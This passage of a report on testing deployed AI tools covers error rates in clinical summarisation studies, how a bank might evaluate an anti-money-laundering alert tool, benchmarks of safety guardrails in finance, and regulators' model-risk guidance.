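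This method can produce false alarms. If the search misses the one letter that mentions an operation, Gemini will treat a true statement about it as unsupported. Gemini also has to reject any inference that requires outside medical knowledge, even a correct one. It can also miss real errors. Shah and colleagues do not report how often its verdicts matched clinicians' on these summaries, so a hospital cannot correct the figures the way medical researchers correct the results of a screening test.

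Shah and colleagues published the number of errors but not the harm ratings. A wrong author for a note and a wrong dose of insulin could each count as one error. In their manual review, most errors involved confusing the order of events, numbers, or people's roles, or misunderstanding the overall plan, such as describing tests for a lung problem as tests for a heart problem. Some of these errors could certainly affect care, but the average of 2.33 does not show how often.

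The method also cannot find omissions. Haredasht, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, describe one that can. Clinicians list the most important facts a summary should include, and several models vote on whether each fact is there. The majority vote agreed closely with a panel of physicians, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single human expert. But clinicians have to write a list for each patient, which is practical for a fixed test set but much less practical for thousands of unplanned summaries a month.

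Users' ratings can't reliably show whether ChatEHR's summaries are accurate. Only about 5 per cent of users give feedback, and about two-thirds of it is positive. For queries that asked for a patient's history, 72.6 per cent of ratings were a thumbs-up, but that may only mean that the summary was clear and plausible.

### Checking notes sentence by sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check AI notes much more closely. They ran 18 experiments with 25 consultation transcripts each, producing 450 notes. GPT-4 wrote each note from a single conversation, usually a mock family-practice consultation, rather than from a patient's whole record.

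Two doctors checked every sentence in each note against the transcript, and every sentence in the transcript against the note. If they disagreed, a senior clinician decided. The reviewers counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note left it out. They called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

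Of the 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47 per cent) contained hallucinations. Of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes wrongly left out 1,712 (3.45 per cent). Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major (44 per cent against 17). But omissions were so much more common that major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by 286 to 84. A hospital that concentrated on hallucinations because they are more often major would miss most of the major errors.

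The overall rates do not describe any tool that a hospital would buy, because they combine results from good and bad instructions. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before it wrote the note. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total for all 18 experiments. Another experiment produced only one major hallucination and ten major omissions. The model's instructions were to include important negative findings, such as the absence of a fever, and to write "unknown" if the transcript did not give the status of a problem. A hospital could use a similar instruction to make its tool less likely to write "no known allergies" when the record does not mention allergies.

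In the best result for omissions, none of the 25 notes had a major one. That is encouraging, but the true rate in similar notes could still be as high as 11 per cent. The team also improved its instructions by testing them repeatedly, largely on the same kind of mock consultation, so the instructions may work less well on real consultations. All the researchers worked for Tortus, which was developing a product to write such notes. A hospital considering that product would still want to run its own test.

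### Comparisons with doctors' own summaries

Doctors make mistakes too, so the hospital needs to know whether the tool would make summaries better or worse. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison made at the University Medical Centre in Groningen in April 2025. The researchers collected 292 summaries that physicians had written when patients left the hospital. For each patient, they also had GPT-4o write a summary through a tool built into the hospital's record system, and nobody edited the result.

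Eight clinicians took part, and two of them rated each pair of summaries without being told which was the AI's. They scored completeness, correctness and conciseness out of 5 each. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the AI and the physicians. However, the AI scored lower on completeness and higher on conciseness, as its summaries averaged 124 words and the physicians' averaged 204. The total is a poor measure of safety because a shorter summary does not make up for a missing diagnosis.

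The clinicians were also less willing to rely on the AI summaries. Both reviewers would have trusted 95.5 per cent of the physicians' summaries in routine care, but only 85.3 per cent of the AI's. Both rejected nine AI summaries and none of the physicians'. Twenty of the AI summaries scored 2 or less for completeness. Half of these left out part of what had happened in hospital, and nearly half left out part of the plan for further care.

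Mehri and colleagues report that the reviewers noticed no hallucinations. This is weak evidence that there were none, because the reviewers could not see the patients' records. They could spot an implausible statement or a disagreement between the two summaries, but they could not tell whether a plausible detail that appeared in only one was true. They probably also would not have noticed if both summaries left out the same fact. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors often read discharge summaries without the full record. The test is therefore a realistic measure of whether such readers would trust a summary, but it does not measure whether the summary is accurate enough to trust.

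*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares AI and physician summaries of 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. Twenty-two senior physicians reviewed the summaries without knowing which were which. They rated their quality about equally, but found an average of 2.91 errors per AI summary and 1.82 per physician summary. Individual errors were about equally harmful in the two groups, but the AI summaries contained more of them and so received a higher average score for potential harm, 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7. Both scores are low, and only one AI summary had the potential to cause permanent harm.

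Humans also tend to do better in other comparisons, though not always by much. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' notes scored 4.50 out of 5 for patient safety and the AI's scored 4.06. For the simulated family-practice records, raters preferred the AI summary in 25 of 70 cases. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from transcripts and checked them the same way as GPT-4's. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions.

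All these comparisons assume that a doctor would otherwise write a summary. In a clinic, the doctor may instead search the record in a hurry and overlook things that a summary would have included. Shah and colleagues describe a biopsy that pathologists could not fully identify after almost 70 specialised stains. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from another hospital, which led them to the answer. One case cannot show how often this happens, but a fair test of the hospital's tool should also count what clinicians miss without it. For example, some clinicians could prepare for appointments with the summary and others with only the record, and reviewers could check which important facts each group knew.

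### Errors that physicians report

In August and September 2024, ten physicians in San Diego tried a summarising tool on recent patient records. The tool came from Epic, which supplies the hospital's record system, and used the original GPT-4 from March 2023. Kahl and colleagues collected the physicians' comments on 147 summaries. Reviewers found 71 instances of praise in these comments, 46 complaints about missing information and only five about hallucinations or other false statements.

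Some of the missing information never reached the model. The tool could handle only 8,192 tokens (pieces of words) at a time, and one physician complained that this left room for just two notes. Newer models can read far more, so this problem should now be less common. Other missing information was in the notes the model had read. One summary, for example, did not mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant. Kahl and colleagues suspect that some omissions occurred because emergency and family doctors need different information, but the tool used the same instructions for both.

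These numbers come from physicians' comments on what they noticed. The physicians did not check each statement against the record, so the numbers are not error rates. As Kahl and colleagues say, missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, so the real gap between omissions and hallucinations may be even larger than the comments suggest.

A later Stanford study also relied on physicians' reports, but it collected them during real work and used a newer model. Its tool, MedAgentBrief, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft a summary of each patient's hospital stay every night. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* explains that the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received the drafts by email each morning and could use or ignore them. The pilot ran for ten weeks from August 2025, and *JAMA Network Open* published the results in May 2026.

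The physicians used the AI's text for 219 of 384 discharged patients and gave feedback on 100 summaries. They reported omissions in 25 of these, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They thought that 88 could have done no harm even without editing, and that one was likely to cause moderate harm. That summary described a patient's switch from intravenous antibiotics to tablets without explaining that the original treatment was complete and that the tablets were to prevent a different problem. Independent reviewers later judged that the summary posed no risk, which shows that harm ratings can depend heavily on who gives them.

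The results are good, but they may overstate the tool's safety. Physicians had used 88 of the 100 summaries that received feedback. If they tended to ignore the worst drafts, the sample contained too few of them.

### Why the error rates cannot be compared directly

A supplier could choose a very low or very high figure from these studies, depending on the point it wanted to make.

| Study | Model that wrote the summaries | Who looked for errors | Invented or contradicted facts | Omissions |
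|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues | Models in ChatEHR | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with passages from the record | 2.33 per summary | Not counted |
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4 | Two doctors, with the transcript | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Williams and colleagues, emergency visits | GPT-4 | Two emergency doctors, with the original note | Hallucinations in 42% of summaries, inaccuracies in 10% | In 47% of summaries |
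| Mehri and colleagues | GPT-4o | Two clinicians, without the record | None noticed | 6.8% of summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness |
| Kahl and colleagues | GPT-4 | Ten physicians, in free comments | 5 complaints about 147 summaries | 46 complaints about 147 summaries |
| Stanford | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Physicians on the ward, in voluntary feedback | Hallucinations in 2% of summaries, inaccuracies in 20% | In 25% of summaries |

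Part of the difference comes from the unit. Asgari and colleagues' notes had about 29 sentences each. If 1.47 per cent of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, the share of notes with at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 0.35,

or 35 per cent. This is close to the 42 per cent for the emergency department summaries, although 1.47 looks much smaller than 42. The true share would be lower if several errors tended to occur in the same note, but a supplier that advertises "a hallucination rate of 1.47 per cent" could still be selling a tool that invents something in a third of its notes.

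The same problem affects reviews of the field. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, notes that published hallucination rates range from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent. The lowest figure matches Asgari and colleagues' rate per sentence, so not all the rates can be read as shares of summaries. It also cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested a tool on data from other institutions or patient groups and only one analysed the risks to patients.

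The studies also define errors differently. Shah and colleagues count a statement that contradicts the record as an inaccuracy. Asgari and colleagues count it as a hallucination, and such contradictions made up almost a third of the hallucinations they found. For the emergency department summaries, an error counted as a hallucination only if the correct information was not in the original note. The same false statement could therefore raise the hallucination rate in one study and the inaccuracy rate in another.

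The source material also affects the results. The emergency department study used records from which software had removed identifying details, and GPT-4 sometimes filled the gaps. This caused 15 of the 48 hallucinations in the study, including the most dangerous one, in which the summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the diagnosis was migraine. The tool might not make these errors with complete records. But each summary covered only one note, typically about 800 words long, and combining years of notes is much harder.

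Finally, the number of errors found depends on how closely the summaries are checked. Stanford's ward physicians reported hallucinations in 2 per cent of MedAgentBrief's summaries, while Gemini found an average of 0.73 hallucinations in each ChatEHR summary. MedAgentBrief may well be more accurate, since it has one fixed task. But busy physicians may have missed errors that an automatic check would catch, and Gemini may have raised false alarms. To find out which tool is better, the hospital would have to run both on the same records and have the same people check the results in the same way.

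### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Hospitals usually rely on clinicians to correct these mistakes. In Groningen, clinicians who use the tool in routine work must review and edit its drafts, and Stanford tells ChatEHR's users to check its answers.

An experiment with a related task gives reason to doubt that this is enough. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues, in 2025, asked 20 primary care physicians to deal with 18 patient messages. Each message came with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical information service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately.

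If clinicians missed errors in summaries at the same rate, they would catch only about a third. In a hospital that produces 500 summaries a day, 2 per cent of them with a serious error, about seven of the ten faulty summaries would get through each day. This is a rough guide, because the experiment was small and simulated, and replying to a message is a different task from reading a summary. Clinicians might catch more errors if they already know the patient, and fewer if they have never met the patient and have to open a long record to check anything.

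Clinicians may catch more omissions if they know what to look for. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a study of tools that write notes from consultations, suggests concentrating on what the tools most often leave out: patients' social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms that patients report. A hospital could give its clinicians a similar list based on its own tests. But the list would draw attention away from other facts, so the hospital would need to check that clinicians did not start missing those.

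Checking also takes time, which is what the tool is supposed to save. Shah and colleagues value the time saved by the chat window at about $2.2 million a year, assuming each query saves ten minutes of searching the record. If clinicians searched the record to check every answer, much of that saving would disappear. In the MedAgentBrief pilot, physicians believed they saved more than ten minutes per summary, but according to the record system's logs, they saved three minutes at most. Stanford's researchers think checking and editing a draft felt easier than writing from scratch. The physicians also reported less burnout, although the pilot had no comparison group working without the tool.

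Shah and colleagues warn that clinicians may check less as they get used to a tool that is usually right, and recommend monitoring whether users open the original documents. Bitterman, a researcher at the Massachusetts hospital group Mass General Brigham, calls human review essential but says that it "isn't a single solution". These warnings are reasonable, but none of the studies of record summaries followed clinicians over months to see whether they caught fewer errors, or measured how often an uncaught error changed a patient's care.

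To find out whether its clinicians become less careful, the hospital could repeat its test with planted errors after six months, using new cases. It could also check the software's logs to see whether clinicians are opening the record less often. If they are catching fewer errors, the hospital could make checking easier, for example by linking each fact in a summary to its place in the record, as Stanford plans to do for ChatEHR's answers. These links would help clinicians catch invented and contradicted facts, but not omitted facts, because those would have no link.

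A hospital may have to repeat this work when it changes tools. Stanford kept using MedAgentBrief for six months after its pilot, then turned it off in April 2026 to switch to a similar tool from the supplier of its record system. A hospital can reuse its test records and lists of important facts, but it will have to measure again how often clinicians catch errors, because the new tool may make different errors and clinicians may trust it more or less than the old one.

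## A bank testing a compliance tool

The bank tool's worst mistakes are harder to discover than the hospital tool's. If a summary leaves out a patient's allergy, the patient may have a reaction that doctors can trace back to the summary. But when an analyst wrongly closes a money laundering alert, the money moves on and the bank may never discover the mistake.

Suppose a café that usually deposits $4,000 a week deposits $50,000 in cash, and the bank's monitoring software raises an alert. The compliance tool collects the customer's history, earlier alerts and details of linked accounts, then recommends closing or escalating the alert and drafts the reasons. An analyst accepts or rejects the recommendation.

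### What the two mistakes cost

A wrong closure lets a criminal keep using the account, and the bank fails to report a customer it may be legally required to report. If regulators find many such cases, they can fine the bank. A wrong escalation usually does much less harm. An investigator spends time on an innocent customer, who may have to explain a payment or wait for it. But too many wrong escalations can leave investigators little time for real crimes.

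Suppose a bank has 100,000 alerts a year, and 3 per cent of them, or 3,000, are truly suspicious. Three imaginary tools would produce these results.

| Tool | Accuracy | Suspicious alerts wrongly closed | Innocent alerts wrongly escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every alert | 97% | 3,000 | 0 |
| Escalates 90% of suspicious alerts and closes 90% of innocent ones | 90% | 300 | 9,700 |
| Escalates 95% of suspicious alerts and closes 80% of innocent ones | 80% | 150 | 19,400 |

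Ranking the tools by accuracy would put a useless one first and the one that misses the fewest suspicious alerts last. Choosing the 80 per cent tool over the 90 per cent tool would prevent 150 wrong closures but add 9,700 wrong escalations, or about 65 for each wrong closure prevented. If an investigation takes two hours, that is about 130 hours of work to catch one more suspicious alert. The bank might willingly spend that time to catch the financing of terrorism, but not to catch a small tax fraud. It should set a limit on wrong escalations before it sees any test results, or it may be tempted to pick one that suits the tool it has already bought.

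### Finding enough suspicious alerts

A test of 1,000 random alerts will include only about 30 suspicious ones. Even if the tool escalates all 30, its miss rate could be as high as 9.5 per cent under the zero-failure formula, which would mean about 285 wrong closures a year. To lower that upper limit to 1 per cent, the bank needs about 300 suspicious alerts, which would require a random sample of 10,000.

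The bank can avoid most of this work by enriching the sample. It could take 300 suspicious alerts from past investigations and add 700 innocent ones, so the test still has 1,000 alerts. If the tool escalates all 300 suspicious alerts, the limit on the miss rate is 1 per cent, or 30 wrong closures a year. Wrong escalations are common, so 700 innocent alerts are enough to measure them. If the tool escalates 20 per cent of the innocent alerts, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

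An enriched sample overstates how often a tool's escalations are right, because it contains ten times the usual share of suspicious alerts. In this test, the 80 per cent tool would escalate 285 suspicious alerts and 140 innocent ones, so two-thirds of its escalations would be right. In a year of real use, it would escalate 2,850 suspicious alerts and 19,400 innocent ones, so only about one in eight would be right. A manager who used the test figure to plan staffing would hire far too few investigators.

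The 300 cases also need to be varied. If they all involve large cash deposits, the test will not show whether the tool can recognise a chain of shell companies. Several alerts about the same criminal group add less information than the same number about unrelated customers.

### Re-examining closed alerts

A bank's own records are an unreliable reference standard because every alert an analyst closed is recorded as innocent, even if the analyst was wrong. Suppose analysts caught 2,400 of last year's 3,000 suspicious alerts and wrongly closed the other 600. A new tool that made the same decisions would score perfectly against the records, although it would miss a fifth of the suspicious alerts. A better tool that also escalated 500 of the 600 would score worse, because those 500 escalations would count as errors.

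Experts therefore need to re-examine a sample of closed alerts without knowing what the analyst or the tool decided. The bank should do this before launch, to correct its test set, and continue afterwards.

Random sampling is again inefficient. The 80 per cent tool would close 77,750 alerts a year, of which 150, or about one in 520, would be suspicious. Experts who re-examined a random 1,000 of these would expect to find two suspicious alerts, and would have a 14 per cent chance of finding none. They would find more by concentrating on the closed alerts most likely to be suspicious. If 5,000 of the closed alerts involve high-risk customers and include 100 of the 150 mistakes, a sample of 500 from this group would turn up about ten, compared with about one in a sample of 500 from all the closed alerts. The bank should still check some alerts from low-risk customers, because it may be mistaken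 about who is low-risk.

Later events can also reveal that the bank wrongly closed an alert, for example when the police ask about the customer six months later. This evidence is valuable, but it arrives late, and for many customers it will never arrive.

The bank also has to test its analysts with the tool. If an analyst must approve every closure, a suspicious alert is closed only if both the tool and the analyst get it wrong. But an analyst who sees 77,750 proposed closures, of which more than 99 per cent are correct, has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. The bank can measure how often analysts catch the tool's mistakes by planting known suspicious alerts with a recommendation to close them, much as the hospital plants errors in summaries. If analysts catch only a third of the planted alerts, 100 of the tool's 150 wrong closures will still go through each year.

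### Checking the tool's reasons

A regulator may ask years later why the bank closed an alert, so the tool's explanations need testing too. Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, identify three dangers: the tool may invent facts, fail to show where its facts came from, or give reasons that have little to do with its decision. (AML stands for anti-money laundering.)

They propose a tool that first gathers a fixed set of evidence, including the bank's policies, guidance on known laundering methods, the customer's background, the trigger for the alert and a map of linked transactions. The tool must then cite this evidence and separate what supports its conclusion from what contradicts it or is missing. Listing missing evidence is particularly useful. If the tool finds no information about the source of the café's cash, it should report that instead of writing that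 the source appears legitimate.

Torres and colleagues also run counterfactual checks, in which testers change a small detail and see whether the recommendation and the reasons change sensibly. Suppose the tool recommends escalating the café's alert and gives as its reason that the deposit is far above the café's normal takings. Testers could cut the deposit to $4,000 and run the alert again. If the tool still recommends escalation but gives a different reason, the size of the deposit may not have mattered much to the original recommendation.

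Testers can run these checks on any alert, even if nobody knows whether it is truly suspicious, which helps when confirmed cases are scarce. But the checks measure only consistency, so a tool that consistently treats large cash deposits by cafés as harmless could pass.

Torres and colleagues conclude that systems with such controls can provide practical support for reviewing alerts, but their work is a research proposal, not a bank's report on a tool its analysts use. The main published tests of AI safety in finance cover a different part of the application, its guardrails.

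### Ready-made guardrails in finance

A bank might want a guardrail to stop an analyst from getting confidential details about an unrelated client, or to stop the tool from drafting an email that warns a customer about an investigation. It could save time by using a ready-made guardrail from a large AI company. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well four of these guardrails work in finance. The paper is from Bloomberg, which sells financial data and software.

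They started from the laws and rules that apply to investment firms, brokers and their technology suppliers, and drew up 14 categories of risk. Several are general risks, such as offensive language, discrimination, defamation, the exposure of personal information, and attempts to trick the system. One called "social media headline risk" covers violence, weapons, drugs and other subjects that could embarrass a firm. Others cover false premises, irrelevant material and advice on non-financial matters.

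Other categories are specific to business or finance. "Confidential disclosure" covers sensitive business information. "Financial services misconduct" includes insider information, market manipulation and bribery. "Financial services impartiality" covers recommending trades or brokers and predicting prices. A question such as "Should I buy SPY today?" (SPY is a fund that tracks the US stock market) is harmless in most chatbots, but a financial firm could face legal trouble if its application answered it. The last two categories let a firm add the rules of a particular country or product.

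The test data came from four red-teaming events on Bloomberg's question-answering applications, which draw on sources such as news and company filings. The participants included specialists in security, AI engineering and finance. For most examples, at least three trained reviewers voted on whether each input or output was safe. The data contained 10,400 inputs, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, 772 of them unsafe. Experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that no guardrail should block.

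Gehrmann and colleagues ran each guardrail twice, first with its standard instructions and then with instructions expanded to describe the financial categories. The table gives the percentages in that order.

| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs caught | Unsafe outputs caught | Ordinary questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7 / 2 | 1 / 0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22 / 23 | 12 / 13 | 0.2 / 5.2 |
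| AEGIS | 17 / 22 | 11 / 12 | 0.5 / 0.8 |
| ShieldGemma | 10 / 35 | 2 / 25 | 0.0 / 32.8 |

With standard instructions, none of the guardrails caught even a quarter of the unsafe inputs, and they did worse on outputs. Expanded instructions were a poor fix. Llama Guard 3 caught only 1 percentage point more of the unsafe inputs but flagged 26 times as many ordinary questions. ShieldGemma improved most, catching 73 per cent of the inputs that broke the impartiality rules, but it also flagged about 213 of the 649 ordinary questions.

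False alarms are a serious problem because real misuse is rare. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a guardrail that flags 1 per cent of harmless requests when one request in 10,000 is malicious. Even if it catches every malicious request, it will block about 100 harmless ones for each malicious one.

Bloomberg's researchers suspect that training fixed what each guardrail classifies as unsafe so firmly that new instructions could not change it. Differences between categories cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the guardrails also performed poorly on headline risk, which they were built to detect. Their developers had reported F1 scores of 0.94 for Llama Guard 3, 0.83 for ShieldGemma and 0.76 for AEGIS on their own tests. (F1 combines the share of unsafe items that a guardrail catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) On Bloomberg's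 headline-risk examples, Llama Guard 3 scored lowest, at 0.34, while ShieldGemma scored 0.55 and AEGIS 0.58.

The low overall detection rates make the guardrails look worse than they are. Their developers did not design them to block irrelevant questions or requests for a share tip, so low rates in these categories reflect a mismatch between the product and the job. Attempts to trick the system made up 1,687 of the unsafe inputs. Meta, which makes Llama Guard, offers a separate product for detecting such attempts, but Gehrmann and colleagues did not test it.

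Bloomberg also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. It sells specialist technology to financial firms, so it benefits if they believe that general-purpose products are inadequate. Its researchers chose the categories and ran the test on the company's own applications. The figures may still be right, but a similar result from an independent team would be more convincing. All four guardrails are also now old, dating from 2024 or earlier.

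### Newer tests of guardrails

A broader test found that some guardrails do much better in finance. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on examples from eight fields. The finance examples covered fraud, insider trading, money laundering and other misconduct. IBM's smaller Granite Guardian caught 86 per cent of the unsafe examples, and WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, caught 77 per cent. Llama Guard 3 caught 49 per cent, the original Llama Guard about 14 per cent and the larger version of ShieldGemma only 1 per cent. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none.

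Gehrmann and colleagues were therefore right that some popular guardrails are weak, but their result does not apply to every product. Newer or larger guardrails were not always better, either. IBM's larger model caught 74 per cent of the unsafe finance examples, 12 percentage points less than its smaller one.

Even Granite Guardian's result might not be good enough for a bank. Its F1 score of 0.904 implies that it wrongly flagged about 4 per cent of the safe examples, if the test contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones. Suppose a bank's staff make 10,000 requests a day, ten of them unsafe. At those rates, the guardrail would catch about nine of the ten but also flag more than 400 harmless requests. Staff who had to review them all would soon stop taking the flags seriously.

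Language models wrote the examples in this test, including safe ones that they made by rewriting unsafe ones. Real requests from bank staff may be shorter, vaguer and full of internal abbreviations, so a guardrail could perform quite differently on them.

In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Alibaba, built a test from financial rules instead of general ideas of harm. They used a language model to extract prohibited conduct from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents, and experts helped organise it into 35 types. Models then wrote questions and answers about each type. Three financial experts labelled the test set. They initially agreed on 86.9 per cent of it and discarded 30 items they could not agree on, which left 1,020 pairs of questions and answers.

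Many of the questions come in closely matched versions, such as how to fabricate financial statements and how to identify fabricated ones. This is a useful test for the bank because its analysts often ask about crimes they want to detect. A guardrail that reacts to the words "launder money" would block much of their work. Dou and colleagues also found that 2.9 per cent of the pairs, about 30, combined a harmless question with an answer that broke the rules, which a guardrail that screens only questions would miss.

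The researchers trained a fairly small model, also called FinGuard, to detect violations. It had an F1 score of 0.90 on questions and 0.85 on answers. The best general-purpose model they tested, Qwen3.5, is about 50 times larger but scored only 0.79 and 0.64. But FinGuard had an advantage because its training material came from the same process as the test. Its lead might be smaller on questions from a real bank, especially one outside China.

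The test is also broad rather than deep. It has only 118 pairs on money laundering and illegal finance together, and only about 19 of the answers are unsafe. Even if a guardrail caught all 19, its true miss rate on similar answers could be about 15 per cent. A bank could use this test to choose two or three guardrails to try, but it would need many more examples from its own work to measure how often they fail.

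None of these tests measures whether a tool makes the right decision about an alert. A tool could have a perfect guardrail and still close every suspicious alert, because a recommendation to close an alert doesn't break any content rule.

### Model-risk guidance for US banks

Long before banks used language models, they used mathematical models to set loan terms and estimate losses, and regulators have guidance on how to check those models. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced guidance from 2011. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026), is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also replaces a 2021 statement about models that help banks comply with anti-money-laundering law.

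SR 26-2 ties the amount of checking to a model's materiality, which consists of its exposure (how much its output matters to the bank's decisions) and its purpose (what the bank uses it for). The agencies generally consider a model riskier if it helps the bank meet a legal requirement. By this standard, a tool that reviews 100,000 money-laundering alerts a year would deserve close scrutiny, while one that suggests subject lines for marketing emails would need very little.

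The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective, and have the authority to get it changed. This would rule out letting the team that built the alert tool also choose the test cases, label them and decide whether it passed. Review by a junior analyst who can spot a flaw but cannot delay the launch would not be enough either.

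Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. A bank can do this fairly easily for a credit model, because borrowers eventually repay or default. It is much harder for alerts, because the bank may never learn whether a customer was a criminal. The nearest substitute is to have experts re-examine closed alerts, but their opinions are a weaker check than a record of repayments.

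Banks should also validate models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code and training data secret. They can still ask how the supplier developed and tested the model, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and monitor whether it remains suitable. A supplier's general test results would not satisfy this advice on their own. A bank should also consider further analysis before using a model for a new purpose, such as reviewing sanctions alerts with a tool that has only passed tests on cash deposits.

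### Generative AI and the gap in the guidance

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because it is new and changing quickly. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software. If a bank's monitoring system uses statistics to decide which payments look unusual, the guidance covers that system but not the language model that reviews its alerts. If the monitoring system uses only fixed rules, the guidance covers neither.

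Under the guidance, banks should use their existing risk management and governance practices to determine the right controls for anything outside its scope. A sensible bank would probably apply the guidance's principles to its alert tool anyway, because independent review and tests against real outcomes are useful whatever the technology. SR 26-2 is not binding even for the models it covers. The Federal Reserve says supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may act if poor management of a model leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

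The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance jointly with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. In its accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised that the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative AI. The agencies were still planning the request in July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a notice from the consulting firm CRA.

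Regulators have started to ask banks about AI during routine examinations, PYMNTS reported in June in *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with regulators' growing efforts to contain the risks.

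The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), published on November 4, is the most detailed US document on the subject and introduces a framework for the agency's examiners. "Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, adopted after an executive order, and the framework covers ordinary banking tools as well as very advanced ones. According to the OCC (2026), the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems than the April guidance does.

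The framework suggests that banks might classify a tool by the consequences of failure, how much power it has to act, and how closely people supervise it, rather than by its sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. For the same reason, an alert tool that closes alerts by itself would need stronger controls than one that only makes recommendations.

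*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the OCC's distinction between two kinds of supervision. A human "in the loop" approves each output before the bank acts on it, while a human "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in. If the bank moved from the first to the second to save time, it would lose whatever protection its analysts had provided, so it should measure that protection first.

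The summary also notes that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For the alert tool, those rare events would be wrongly closed alerts.

The framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). But a bank that knows what its examiners may ask has good reason to prepare answers.

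Britain and Singapore take a broader view of what such guidance should cover. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's model-risk principles have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements. They define models to include methods with qualitative outputs, whereas SR 26-2 covers only those that produce quantitative estimates. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that explicitly include generative AI and agents. An international bank could therefore have to treat its alert tool as a model in London even though the US guidance excludes it.

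## Cases where deployers need breadth and developers need depth

The rule that developers test widely and deployers test one use in depth works for the hospital's summarising tool and the bank's alert tool because each has one job. It works less well for a hospital that gives its staff a general assistant, or for a developer that builds a product for doctors.

How tightly a use is bounded may be a better guide to the testing it needs than whether the tester is a developer or a deployer. A use is tightly bounded if testers can list in advance who will use the application, what material it will receive and what it can do in response. Stanford can prepare correct answers for ChatEHR's automations but not for its chat window. It deploys both, so its role cannot explain why the tests differ.

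An organisation can also change how bounded a use is. A hospital that lacks the resources to test an open chat window could replace it with buttons for three fixed tasks and test those.

An organisation's role still largely determines which tests it can run. OpenAI could give SecureBio a version of its model without biological safeguards, but no hospital could obtain one. Hospitals have pat

' records and clinicians who use them every day, which OpenAI lacks. A deployer that needs evidence about a wide range of uses may therefore depend on the developer for some of it.

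Boundedness is also a poor guide to how deep tests should go. A tool that calculates chemotherapy doses may be no more open-ended than one that plans canteen menus, but it needs much closer testing. Developers test in depth whether a model will help with biological weapons, even though they cannot list the people who might ask for that help. The depth of a test should depend more on how severe the harm could be, though boundedness still helps to decide how many things to test.

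### A general assistant in a Brussels hospital

Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built a chat assistant into its patient record system. The assistant runs Qwen3-235B on the hospital's own server and draws on patients' notes, letters from other institutions, hospital procedures and medical literature. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians and the hospital-wide launch that followed. From May 8 to October 13, 2025, 1,028 physicians, nurses and students had 14,910 conversations with the assistant.

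The table shows what they used it for, as percentages of conversations.

| Use | Pilot | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Finding specific information | 29.2 | 36.8 |
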